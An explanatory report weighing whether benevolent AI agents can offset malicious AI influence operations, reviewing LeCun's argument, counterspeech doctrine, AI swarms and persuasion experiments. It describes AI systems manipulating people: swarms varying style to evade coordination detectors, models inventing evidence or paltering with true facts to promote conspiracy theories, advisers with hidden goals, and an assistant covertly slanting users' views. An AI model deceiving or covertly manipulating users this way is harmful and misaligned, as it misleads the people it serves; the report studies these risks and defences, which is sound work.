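# Can Benevolent AI Agents Offset the Harm Done by Malicious Ones?

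## The claim that good AI will cancel out bad AI

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Operators once needed offices full of paid staff. AI systems can now write the posts, translate them and carry on the conversations that follow. Anyone who wants to correct a falsehood or calm a quarrel can use the same abilities. Here, a malicious agent is an AI system that someone runs to deceive, incite or manipulate people, whether or not its developer built the model for that purpose. A benevolent agent is one that someone runs to correct, calm or warn the people exposed to such harm.

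Benevolent agents work mainly through counterspeech and counter-messaging. Counterspeech responds directly to hateful or harmful speech and tries to change its author or audience without removing the speech. Counter-messaging is a planned campaign to weaken a harmful message, and it can start before or after people encounter that message. Many people assume that one or the other will mostly cancel out the harm done by malicious agents. How far this is true depends on the offset, the share of a harm that a counter-measure undoes or prevents, counted across everyone exposed to the harm, including those who never saw the correction.

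### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of the optimistic view. In January 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, an interviewer for TIME asked him what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. "It's my good AI against your bad AI", LeCun replied. He said smarter, good AIs would take down the badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people.

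LeCun had floated an early form of the idea as a joke in 2016, though by 2024 he no longer marked it as one. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a Facebook post in which LeCun, between tags marking the text as not really serious, proposed using a narrow AI built only to destroy a malevolent general AI. He argued that, given equal computing power, the narrow AI should win because its opponent must also spend resources on taking over the world.

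LeCun expects good AI to be stronger because the people behind it have more resources. Before a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and so will have more powerful AI. In the TIME interview, he also argued for releasing models as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail behind. He doubts that criminals could do much with open models. Business Insider reported his remark to Wired that they would need 2,000 GPUs (the chips that run large AI models) hidden from everyone, plus money and talent. That may hold for the largest projects, but propaganda needs far less. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point to experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the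 voices of invented people.

In LeCun's most concrete scenario, from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), Vladimir Putin has an AI built to talk every American into voting his way. LeCun said it would never reach the voters, because by then an AI assistant would handle all of a person's dealings with the digital world. The propaganda system would have to get past an assistant at least as smart as itself, which would filter out its messages the way a mail program filters spam.

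In its strongest form, the claim is that both sides use the same technology, so advances that improve forgery or persuasion also improve detection and correction. (LeCun made this point in an exchange about software security flaws, kept in a collection of his posts on Hugging Face.) The claim is also that defenders have more people and money, and that they hold the better position because the target's own software controls what gets through.

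LeCun also points to Facebook's record. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he said that automatic detection of hate speech on the site had stood at about 25% five years earlier, and that by the previous year 95% of hate speech was "taken down automatically". He credited the whole improvement to AI. The 95% could be a share of all the hate speech on the site, or a share of the removed posts that software found before a person did. Only the first would show how much harm the system prevented, and it is very hard to know because nobody can simply count the posts that went undetected.

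A bigger difficulty is that the spam filter and the moderation system both work by blocking messages. Their success is no evidence for the popular picture, in which helpful bots answer harmful ones after people have already seen the message. Blocking can also fail. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes a recent case. On October 20, 2026, a day after early voting opened in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools, the kind of assistant LeCun casts as the filter, repeated falsehoods from the video. One episode doesn't establish a failure rate, and the same tools may have stopped many other fakes.

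The TIME interviewer identified a weakness in the police analogy. Police and armies have a monopoly on force, but nobody would have one in a world of open models. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. That is true, but he thereby concedes that a lot of damage can occur even when the good side is stronger.

### The older root in free-speech law

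When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether he trusted people to build systems that are good for humanity on the whole, LeCun replied, "Isn't that what democracy and free speech is all about?" His comparison has a basis in American law, which has held for about a century that the normal cure for bad speech is better speech. The classic statement of that principle comes from a case about a communist meeting in Oakland.

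In 1927, the Supreme Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction under a California law against joining groups that advocated political change through crime or violence. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result because there was other evidence of a conspiracy, but he wrote separately to reject much of the reasoning. In his opinion, reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)*, he wrote that where there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". The Court made his view binding doctrine in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which generally lets the government restrict advocacy only when a speaker aims at immediate lawless action and is likely to cause it. Lawyers call Brandeis's remedy the counterspeech doctrine, and US courts have invoked it repeatedly, according to Freedom Forum's *‘More Speech,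 Not Enforced Silence’*.

People who quote the line tend to drop the condition. Brandeis made an exception for emergencies, where the evil may arrive before there is time to discuss it fully. He was also writing mainly about what a government may forbid. Someone who believes that counterspeech often fails can still accept his rule because they think censorship would be worse.

The opinion also makes a factual claim, that free discussion is "ordinarily adequate protection" against harmful doctrines. This depends on what researchers now call a truth advantage, the hypothesis that true claims persuade more than false ones when argued with equal skill and effort. It also depends on the fact that in 1927 many voices had to come from many people, which Brandeis had no reason to mention.

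### What a malicious AI swarm is

Malicious agents can break that link between voices and people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is a policy article in *Science* whose 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep persistent identities and memories. They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms at once.

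Older, cruder bot networks repeat a message on a schedule, or pile up likes and views, until a platform's ranking system treats it as popular. Such networks still operate. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used an army of bots before the US midterm elections to inflate the view counts of fictitious posts, while AI-made clips of film stars attacking Democrats circulated on X. The campaign used bots to make AI-generated forgeries look popular.

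A swarm would behave differently once inside a community. It could map who talks to whom, pick out receptive groups and write to each in its own slang. Since detectors mostly look for accounts that behave alike, agents with different faces, styles and posting rhythms would be harder to catch. The operator could test thousands of versions of a message and keep the most effective ones. The accounts could also stay for years after an election, posing as neighbours. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry most about the resulting manufactured consensus, because people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence.

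How much of this exists? The older record is modest. In the 2016 Twitter campaign of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed operation run by people, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. As for swarms, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous ones running influence operations at scale. They set out a ladder with four levels:

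- people using AI to write, translate or vary political messages;
- networks of invented personas that people still largely direct;
- agents that adjust their messages and targets with less supervision;
- swarms that revise their own intermediate goals.

They expect mixed human and AI campaigns to come before autonomous ones, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility and models supplying volume. The evidence on autonomous campaigns still comes from simulations. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but the beliefs that shifted were variables in a program. Better tools also do not guarantee more influence. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they sway the public.

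### The defences, and where counter-agents fit

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues ask why "pro-social swarms" could not simply counter malicious ones, and give two reasons for doubt. Social media often rewards outrage, fear and group loyalty, so manipulative material spreads further than civil corrections. Defenders also have ethical reasons not to use deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation, which are much of what makes a malicious swarm effective. This argument concerns likely dynamics and has no measurements behind it, but it identifies a gap in LeCun's case, because superior computing power does not help much if defenders refuse to use the most effective tactics.

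Their own first line of defence is therefore detection. Platforms would scan live traffic for statistically unusual coordination, under public audit, checking which accounts act together rather than whether their posts are true. Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm, which is fairly similar to LeCun's filter. Researchers would run attacks in simulated networks to find out what the detectors miss. Stronger proof of origin, such as cryptographic evidence that a real but possibly anonymous person holds an account, would make fake crowds more expensive to run. An international "AI Influence Observatory" would pool evidence and publish verified incident reports, and advertising rules would stop manipulation from being profitable.

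Schroeder and colleagues also propose defensive agents that would post counter-narratives when manipulation gets past other defenses. Each post would carry a watermark and a label naming its source. They call this perhaps the most perilous of their measures, since a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent or promote itself, and they would allow it only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign. If benevolent agents flooded a platform, their synthetic text would also drown out human voices, which is part of the harm they are meant to prevent. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want the agents to step in only after someone has detected and verified an attack, although they also allow for warning communities before a campaign takes hold.

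This is a long way from bots cancelling bots. The counter-agent that these researchers would accept is labelled, supervised and deliberately outnumbered.

### Four conditions for an offset

Suppose that on the afternoon before an election, a false rumour spreads through a town that the polling place at the Oak Street school has flooded and its voters can vote by text message instead. Some of these voters believe it and plan to stay at home. The election office has a benevolent agent that can write and send corrections. What has to happen for the agent to undo the damage?

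A counter-measure has to reach the people who were harmed. If the agent posts a correction on the election office's own page, the readers will mostly be people who follow the office, and they probably already know where to vote. The correction can get many views this way and offset almost none of the harm. The useful measure of reach is the share of people exposed to the harm whom the counter-measure also reaches.

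The correction has to arrive in time, before the polls close. This is Brandeis's condition again, and the safeguards above make it harder to meet, because the rumour goes unanswered while the office verifies an attack.

It must also change people's minds enough to change what they do. A survey would detect that a voter had gone from believing the rumour to being unsure about it, but she may still stay at home instead of voting.

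A correction's effect also has to last. One day is enough for the rumour about the flooded school, unless new accounts repeat it every hour. The effect would have to last months or years if the rumour were that the office rigs its counts.

Losses at each step of a correction multiply. If the correction reaches half of the misled voters in time, and half of those then vote, it has offset a quarter of the harm. It can also do more harm than good. If it alarms people who had never heard the rumour and keeps some of them at home, it may lose more votes than it saves. That would be a backfire, which means a measured change in the unwanted direction compared with doing nothing, rather than compared with another correction.

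The effect of counterspeech also depends on whose behaviour it is meant to change. The speaker is the account that posted the rumour. The audience is the Oak Street voters whom it might mislead. Onlookers are other people, perhaps from a different district, who come across the exchange and get an impression from it of how normal or acceptable such posts are. A good reply may lead an angry man to stop posting slurs, but a malicious agent has no convictions to give up, and if it adapts to feedback, the reply may only help it write a better lie. Counterspeech against a swarm therefore has to be useful for its effect on the audience and the onlookers.

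### How researchers measure the effect

Studies of persuasion report their results in a few standard units. The simplest is the percentage point. If 60% of Oak Street's voters would normally turn out and the rumour cuts that to 54%, turnout has fallen by 6 percentage points. (It has also fallen by 10 percent, since 6 is a tenth of 60, and news reports often confuse the two.)

Attitudes are harder to compare because surveys use different scales. One may measure trust from 0 to 100 and another from 1 to 7. To put results on a common scale, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If trust in the election office has a standard deviation of 20 points, and a message raises the average from 50 to 54, the effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 standard deviations.

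Showing that a message caused the change is harder. Voters who read the office's correction will probably turn out more than voters who ignored it, but they may have been more likely to vote anyway. In a randomised experiment, the office would text 1,000 voters chosen at random from a group of 2,000. The texted and untexted voters would be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in turnout larger than chance would produce must come from the text.

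If 400 of the 1,000 people open the text, and reading it raises turnout among them by 5 percentage points, that adds 20 voters, or 2 percentage points across the whole group. The 2-point increase is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to get the message, including those who never saw it. An offset depends on this smaller number, because a correction doesn't help people who don't read it. In laboratory studies, every participant usually sees the message, so the results correspond to the 5-point effect.

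## The same chatbot arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that a benevolent agent can change minds comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers to describe a theory they found convincing and say why. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4 then argued against it. The researchers expected the chatbot to do better than earlier debunkers because it has information on almost any theory and can answer the particular evidence a believer brings up. Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, report that belief fell by an average of 20% across more than 2,000 believers and that the drop lasted at least two months.

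That result left open whether the chatbot persuaded people because it was right or because it argued well. If arguing well is enough, a malicious agent can use the same method to promote conspiracy theories.

### One model, both directions

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments in which the same models argued for and against conspiracy theories with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either against the theory or for it, which the researchers call "bunking" and this report calls "promoting". After a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, participants rated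 the theory again.

The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs. If one chatbot had debunked theories for believers while another converted sceptics, any difference in the results could have come from the people rather than the arguments. The results therefore don't show how easily an AI could win over someone who thinks a theory is nonsense.

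In Study 1, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had stripped of nearly all its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Among 1,092 participants, promotion raised belief by 13.6 points on average and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The gap between the two could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a 1-point advantage for debunking to a 4-point advantage for promotion, so a large truth advantage in the average effect is pretty much ruled out for these people. (Both effects exceed one standard deviation, which sounds enormous. But the screening had left only people near the middle of the scale, with a spread of about 11 points, so the raw points are a better guide.)

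Although the averages don't show it, debunking was more likely than promotion to change people's beliefs by a large amount. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion persuaded many people that the theory might be true, while debunking led a smaller group to mostly abandon it. This may be partly because the average participant started at 55 and had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

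Participants also liked the promoting chatbot better than the debunking one. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. They thought both chatbots were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion. These results are less surprising given that everyone had picked a theory they half believed, so the promoting chatbot was supporting a belief they already partly held.

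In a sentence just before the discussion section, Costello and colleagues write that, across all four studies, people rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher, and trusted it 0.09 more, after *debunking* than after promotion. The abstract, the results of Studies 1 and 2 and the discussion all report the opposite. The trust gap in each of those two studies was also 0.09, but in favour of promotion, so the sentence most likely has the two conditions swapped. If it is correct, the later studies must have reversed the earlier ones, and the discussion is wrong.

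### A correction under ideal conditions

Everyone in the promotion group later read a notice that the AI might have given them false information, then talked to a second chatbot, which had the whole earlier transcript and rebutted each false claim in it. This correction cut belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

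That result offsets well over 100% of the harm, the most encouraging number in the paper for anyone who expects good AI to cancel out bad. But it depended on conditions that no defender will have outside a laboratory. The correction reached every exposed person within minutes, after the people responsible for the deception had admitted to it, and the second chatbot had access to exactly what the first had said. The election office in the earlier example would have to find the misled voters, and would probably know less than half of what they had read.

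### What safeguards changed

OpenAI's safeguards rarely stopped GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories. In Study 2, 814 people talked to the model with those safeguards in place. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to, the same rate as the version with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 points when the model debunked it.

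Study 3 added one instruction, to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of debunking hardly changed, at about 11 points, but the effect of promotion dropped to 4.55 points. In about 15% of the promotion conversations, the model never really argued for the theory. Often it started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other conversations, the model did promote the theory, and the effect was 64% of that in Study 2, or between 7 and 8 points.

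So a compliant model could still mislead people while telling the truth. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing true statements side by side so that they imply something false. Paltering was common even when the model was allowed to lie. A second AI system with web access fact-checked the promoting chatbot's claims in Studies 1 and 2 and judged only about a quarter of them false. Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by about 11 points in the most accurate quarter of those conversations. A defence that checks claims one by one would miss much of this paltering.

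An instruction to be truthful protects people only if developers build it into the model, because a malicious operator won't type it in. Costello and colleagues first released this work in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which covered only the three GPT-4o experiments. Study 4, added later, tested four newer models, among the most capable of the time, on 1,272 people. The models had their normal safety settings and permission to invent evidence.

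| Model (developer) | Promoted the theory when told to | Share of false claims when told to promote | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Averaged over these three models, promotion and debunking each moved people about 20 points, far more than with GPT-4o. The samples differed and the newer models wrote about twice as much, so I wouldn't treat the increase as a precise measure of progress, but it doesn't suggest that debunking is becoming more persuasive than promotion. Claude also had the largest promotion effect of the three while making the fewest false claims, which fits the evidence on paltering.

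GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently from the other three models. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%. This is good evidence that a capable model can have a working safeguard. The safeguard would help a lot against someone who has only that model, but an attacker with a choice would use one of the other three, or a model with its safeguards trained away, like the one in Study 1.

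### What people would post afterwards

In Study 4, people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories, so the results only measure intentions.

Here debunking was far more effective than promotion. It reduced the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would publish one against it by 22.2 points. Promotion raised the supporting share by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly different from zero. Promotion by GPT-5.2 lowered the supporting share by 20.8 points.

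Costello and colleagues found that debunking shifted posting about three times as much as promotion did when the model followed its instructions, and 28 times as much in the intention-to-treat comparison, which includes refusals. GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the difference between these figures. Its refusals pushed posts the opposite way, which nearly wiped out the average effect of promotion. On the simple shares above, that average is about a tenth of a percentage point across the four models, and dividing by a number so close to zero can produce almost any ratio. The threefold figure is the one that matters for malicious use, because an attacker will stop using a model that refuses.

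Private belief moved about as far in either direction, so a difference in how many minds changed can't explain why the two directions differed so much in public. The gap persisted even among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side at all. The researchers attribute it to caution. Most people don't want to share something false, and doing so damages their reputation. Someone whose confidence in a theory rises from 50 to 70 may still not want to defend it in front of colleagues, whereas someone who drops from 50 to 30 has an easy decision.

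If this holds for real posts as well as mock ones, it gives defenders an advantage, because debunking one person's beliefs also protects the people who would have read that person's posts. The advantage is smaller against a swarm, which has its own accounts and doesn't need converts to post for it.

### Facts persuade, and so do things that look like facts

Why did equal persuasion on both sides come so easily? The best clue is an experiment on why debunking works. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, started from the 2024 conversation and removed one ingredient at a time. The 1,290 participants were believers this time, with an average confidence of about 82. The full conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The variations did as follows:

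- With no evidence or reasoned argument allowed, belief fell by 3.8 points.
- With the AI told to inform people instead of persuading them, it fell by 11.6.
- With the AI told to be brief, which halved the length, it fell by 13.8.
- With participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds, it fell by 9.1.
- With the conversation presented as a debate, it fell by 11.9.

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. Without them, the model used stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11, and these had little effect. The experiment could only detect differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so warmth or length might still add a smaller effect. The instruction to leave out facts also removed several things at once, including sources and precise claims, so it is unclear which matters most.

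A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's theory lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about an irrelevant topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British adults, found a somewhat bigger loss on political issues, where a single message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

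This matters for benevolent agents on social media, where they can usually post only a single reply. There are two reasons not to expect the full 79%, though. Participants had typed out their reasons for believing before the AI answered them, and a bot replying to a stranger seldom knows that person's reasons. The "brief" conversations in *Just the Facts* also still ran to 588 words each, which leaves more room for facts than a short reply does. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited an AI to human typing speed and about 51 words a message, down from nearly 300, its effect on political attitudes fell by 4.2 points and its lead over champion debaters disappeared.

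The same finding explains why promoting conspiracy theories works. People can't check thirty claims in the middle of a conversation, so they are persuaded by a supply of relevant statements that look like facts, which a model can produce for either side.

### How much advantage the truth has

Conspiracy theories are an awkward test of a truth advantage, because some are hard to settle and a few turn out to be true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions with definite answers, on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct.

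In the first two experiments, GPT-4.5 advised participants on a question they were least sure about. It was no better at arguing for true answers than for false ones. In Experiment 1, it won people over 82% of the time with false answers and 76% with true ones, a difference that could be chance. When all four experiments were pooled, the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. Nearly all of that larger advantage came from people who were confident and right. The AI still talked them out of a correct answer about 60% of the time, compared with 82% for people who were right but only half sure.

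This fits the conspiracy experiments very well, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had selected undecided people, the group for whom Jones and colleagues found that truth makes almost no difference. The pooled analysis was exploratory, but its result makes sense, since people are protected from a good false argument mostly by what they already know.

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues had other participants play the advisor. These human advisors persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%. The truth advantage was about half as large for the AI, although the difference between the two gaps may be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for Brandeis's argument. Free discussion may have favoured the truth partly because people are bad at arguing for falsehoods, a handicap that a language model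 doesn't have.

People also cannot easily learn which chatbot to distrust. In Experiment 3, the AI argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident about. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, an AI that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still won 48% of the time, and one that had always been right won 38%. When the researchers revealed the answers along the way, the AI that had been wrong won 21% of the time and the one that had been right won 67%. For most political rumours, nobody will supply the answers after each conversation.

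### Debunking while events are unfolding

Old conspiracy theories are easier to debunk because decades of rebuttals exist. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of two shootings, when there was much less to cite. One experiment followed the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and the other followed the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

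Compared with an irrelevant chat, talking to the AI lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk one. Compared with a fact sheet of 15 sourced items, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. These effects are roughly half the size of those on established theories in *Just the Facts*, though the models and participants were different. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more often urged caution and asked people what would change their minds.

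Seven points is a respectable result under those conditions, but the timing is a problem. The Trump experiment ran 3 to 11 days after the shooting, and within a week half of Americans had heard claims that it was staged. The debunker is also weak on new events because its training data ends before they happen. In 34 conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. A benevolent agent that made this mistake publicly would give the other side evidence.

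The researchers also checked whether debunking one theory made people more sceptical of the next. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. In the Kirk study, the equivalent test on a church shooting in Michigan found no difference. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower a month later, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back to answer.

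### Rival AIs and the same person

In all of these experiments people heard one AI at a time, whereas LeCun's argument is about a good AI that is present while the bad one is talking. The closest test of this is a small study, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), which gave 120 people tasks such as choosing whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal. For half of the participants, a second AI read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation, but it couldn't block anything.

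This warden reduced how often the manipulative adviser got the decision it wanted from 65.4% to 30.4%. It therefore offset at least half of the manipulator's effect, and probably more, since some people would have made the bad choice without being manipulated. The warden was also a weaker model than the manipulator, so LeCun may be demanding too much when he says the assistant has to be at least as smart as its opponent.

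The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, the warden made people an average of 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision. If we consider a spoiled good decision as bad as a successful manipulation, the warden does more good than harm only where at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. That seems much higher than the share most people encounter when they use AI. But in some tasks the false alarms did little damage. For example, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files instead.

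Another approach is to have two AIs argue with each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known technologies. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading a single AI's argument for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong, did not improve accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 more accurately than a single AI consultant did, and that people who began with mainstream views benefited most.

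Hearing both sides helps more than hearing one side that may be lying. But the experiment by Carro and colleagues offered only two statements to choose from, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A debate also needs an audience that reads both speakers equally and to the end, which someone running a malicious agent has good reason to avoid.

### How long the effects last

The 2024 debunking effect showed no real decline after two months. Political persuasion fades faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after one month. I don't know of a settled explanation for the difference. Perhaps people hear new arguments about politics every week but seldom hear any about conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked.

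Experiments on common myths fall in between. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor had a bigger immediate effect than a textbook passage, but much of that advantage later disappeared. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen that had the same kinds of groups and followed participants for two months. Belief in the myth rebounded by 6 points among people the AI had corrected, but fell by nearly 10 points among people who had only had a neutral chat. Most of the apparent fading therefore came from the fall in the comparison group, and studies that report only the gap between groups can make a correction look more fragile than it is.

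A correction may last without making people better at spotting the next falsehood. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), a four-week study, the AI reliably corrected people while they were using it, but their accuracy on new items without its help declined. A defender would therefore have to keep correcting people, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that persuasive conversations rarely arise on their own.

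There is no comparable figure for promoted conspiracy beliefs, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected everyone immediately. If those beliefs fade as quickly as political attitudes do, some of the harm would go away without the defender's help. That would be little help to the voters of Oak Street, who have only until the polls close.

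## A secretly persuasive chatbot and covert bots on Reddit

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, researchers chose the kind of topic and paid people to discuss it. Outside a study, somebody has to bring the topic up. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, did this crudely by inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to change its users' minds would presumably be subtler. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured the effect of a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026.

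### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had a favourite chatbot could bring a file of their preferences. For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version and earned money for small tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Trust in the assistant rose slightly over that month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

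The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. A control group kept the ordinary assistant. A second group also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot at the end. The third group, of 1,422 people, got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.

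The instruction was fairly restrained. The assistant had to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then add a sentence or two supporting its side on basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no natural opening came. The topic should have made its task easier, because few Americans have firm views on basic income, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and ordinary questions about money offer plenty of openings.

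Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also estimated that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, and the margin of error on the 0.034 reaches zero. Weekly surveys showed no effect building up.

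### Why the covert version did so little

The most obvious cause is that many people never encountered the message. The researchers had expected basic income to come up for nearly everyone, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third of the covert group. They then changed the platform for all three groups, adding an economics story to the daily news digest and suggesting economic questions on the home page. That raised the share to 60%. The other 40% never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

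But missing 40% of people can't produce a tenfold gap by itself. Getting the covert assistant raised the share of people who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives about 0.068 standard deviations for the people the message reached. So poor reach explains a factor of two, and a factor of about five remains because those who heard the argument mostly weren't persuaded by it.

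Part of the reason is probably that the covert chatbot said so little about basic income. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in a typical open one. More of these brief mentions didn't help either. Participants whose earlier chats had suggested many openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their views moved no further.

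The survey's timing also favors the open conversation, because people answered straight after it, while the covert remarks could be weeks old. Among people who'd had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, or two-fifths of the open conversation's. Those people weren't a random group, so this is only suggestive. If the open effect faded as fast as political persuasion did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it would also fall to around 0.14 after a month, which is still four times the covert result. The researchers had planned to measure the fading with a second survey four weeks later, but dropped it when the covert effect turned out so small.

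The models were persuasive enough. In a separate test, one open conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the two models that ran the assistant. In a more worrying pilot during the first month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably to half of them. The instruction moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can work reasonably well when the user is already discussing the subject.

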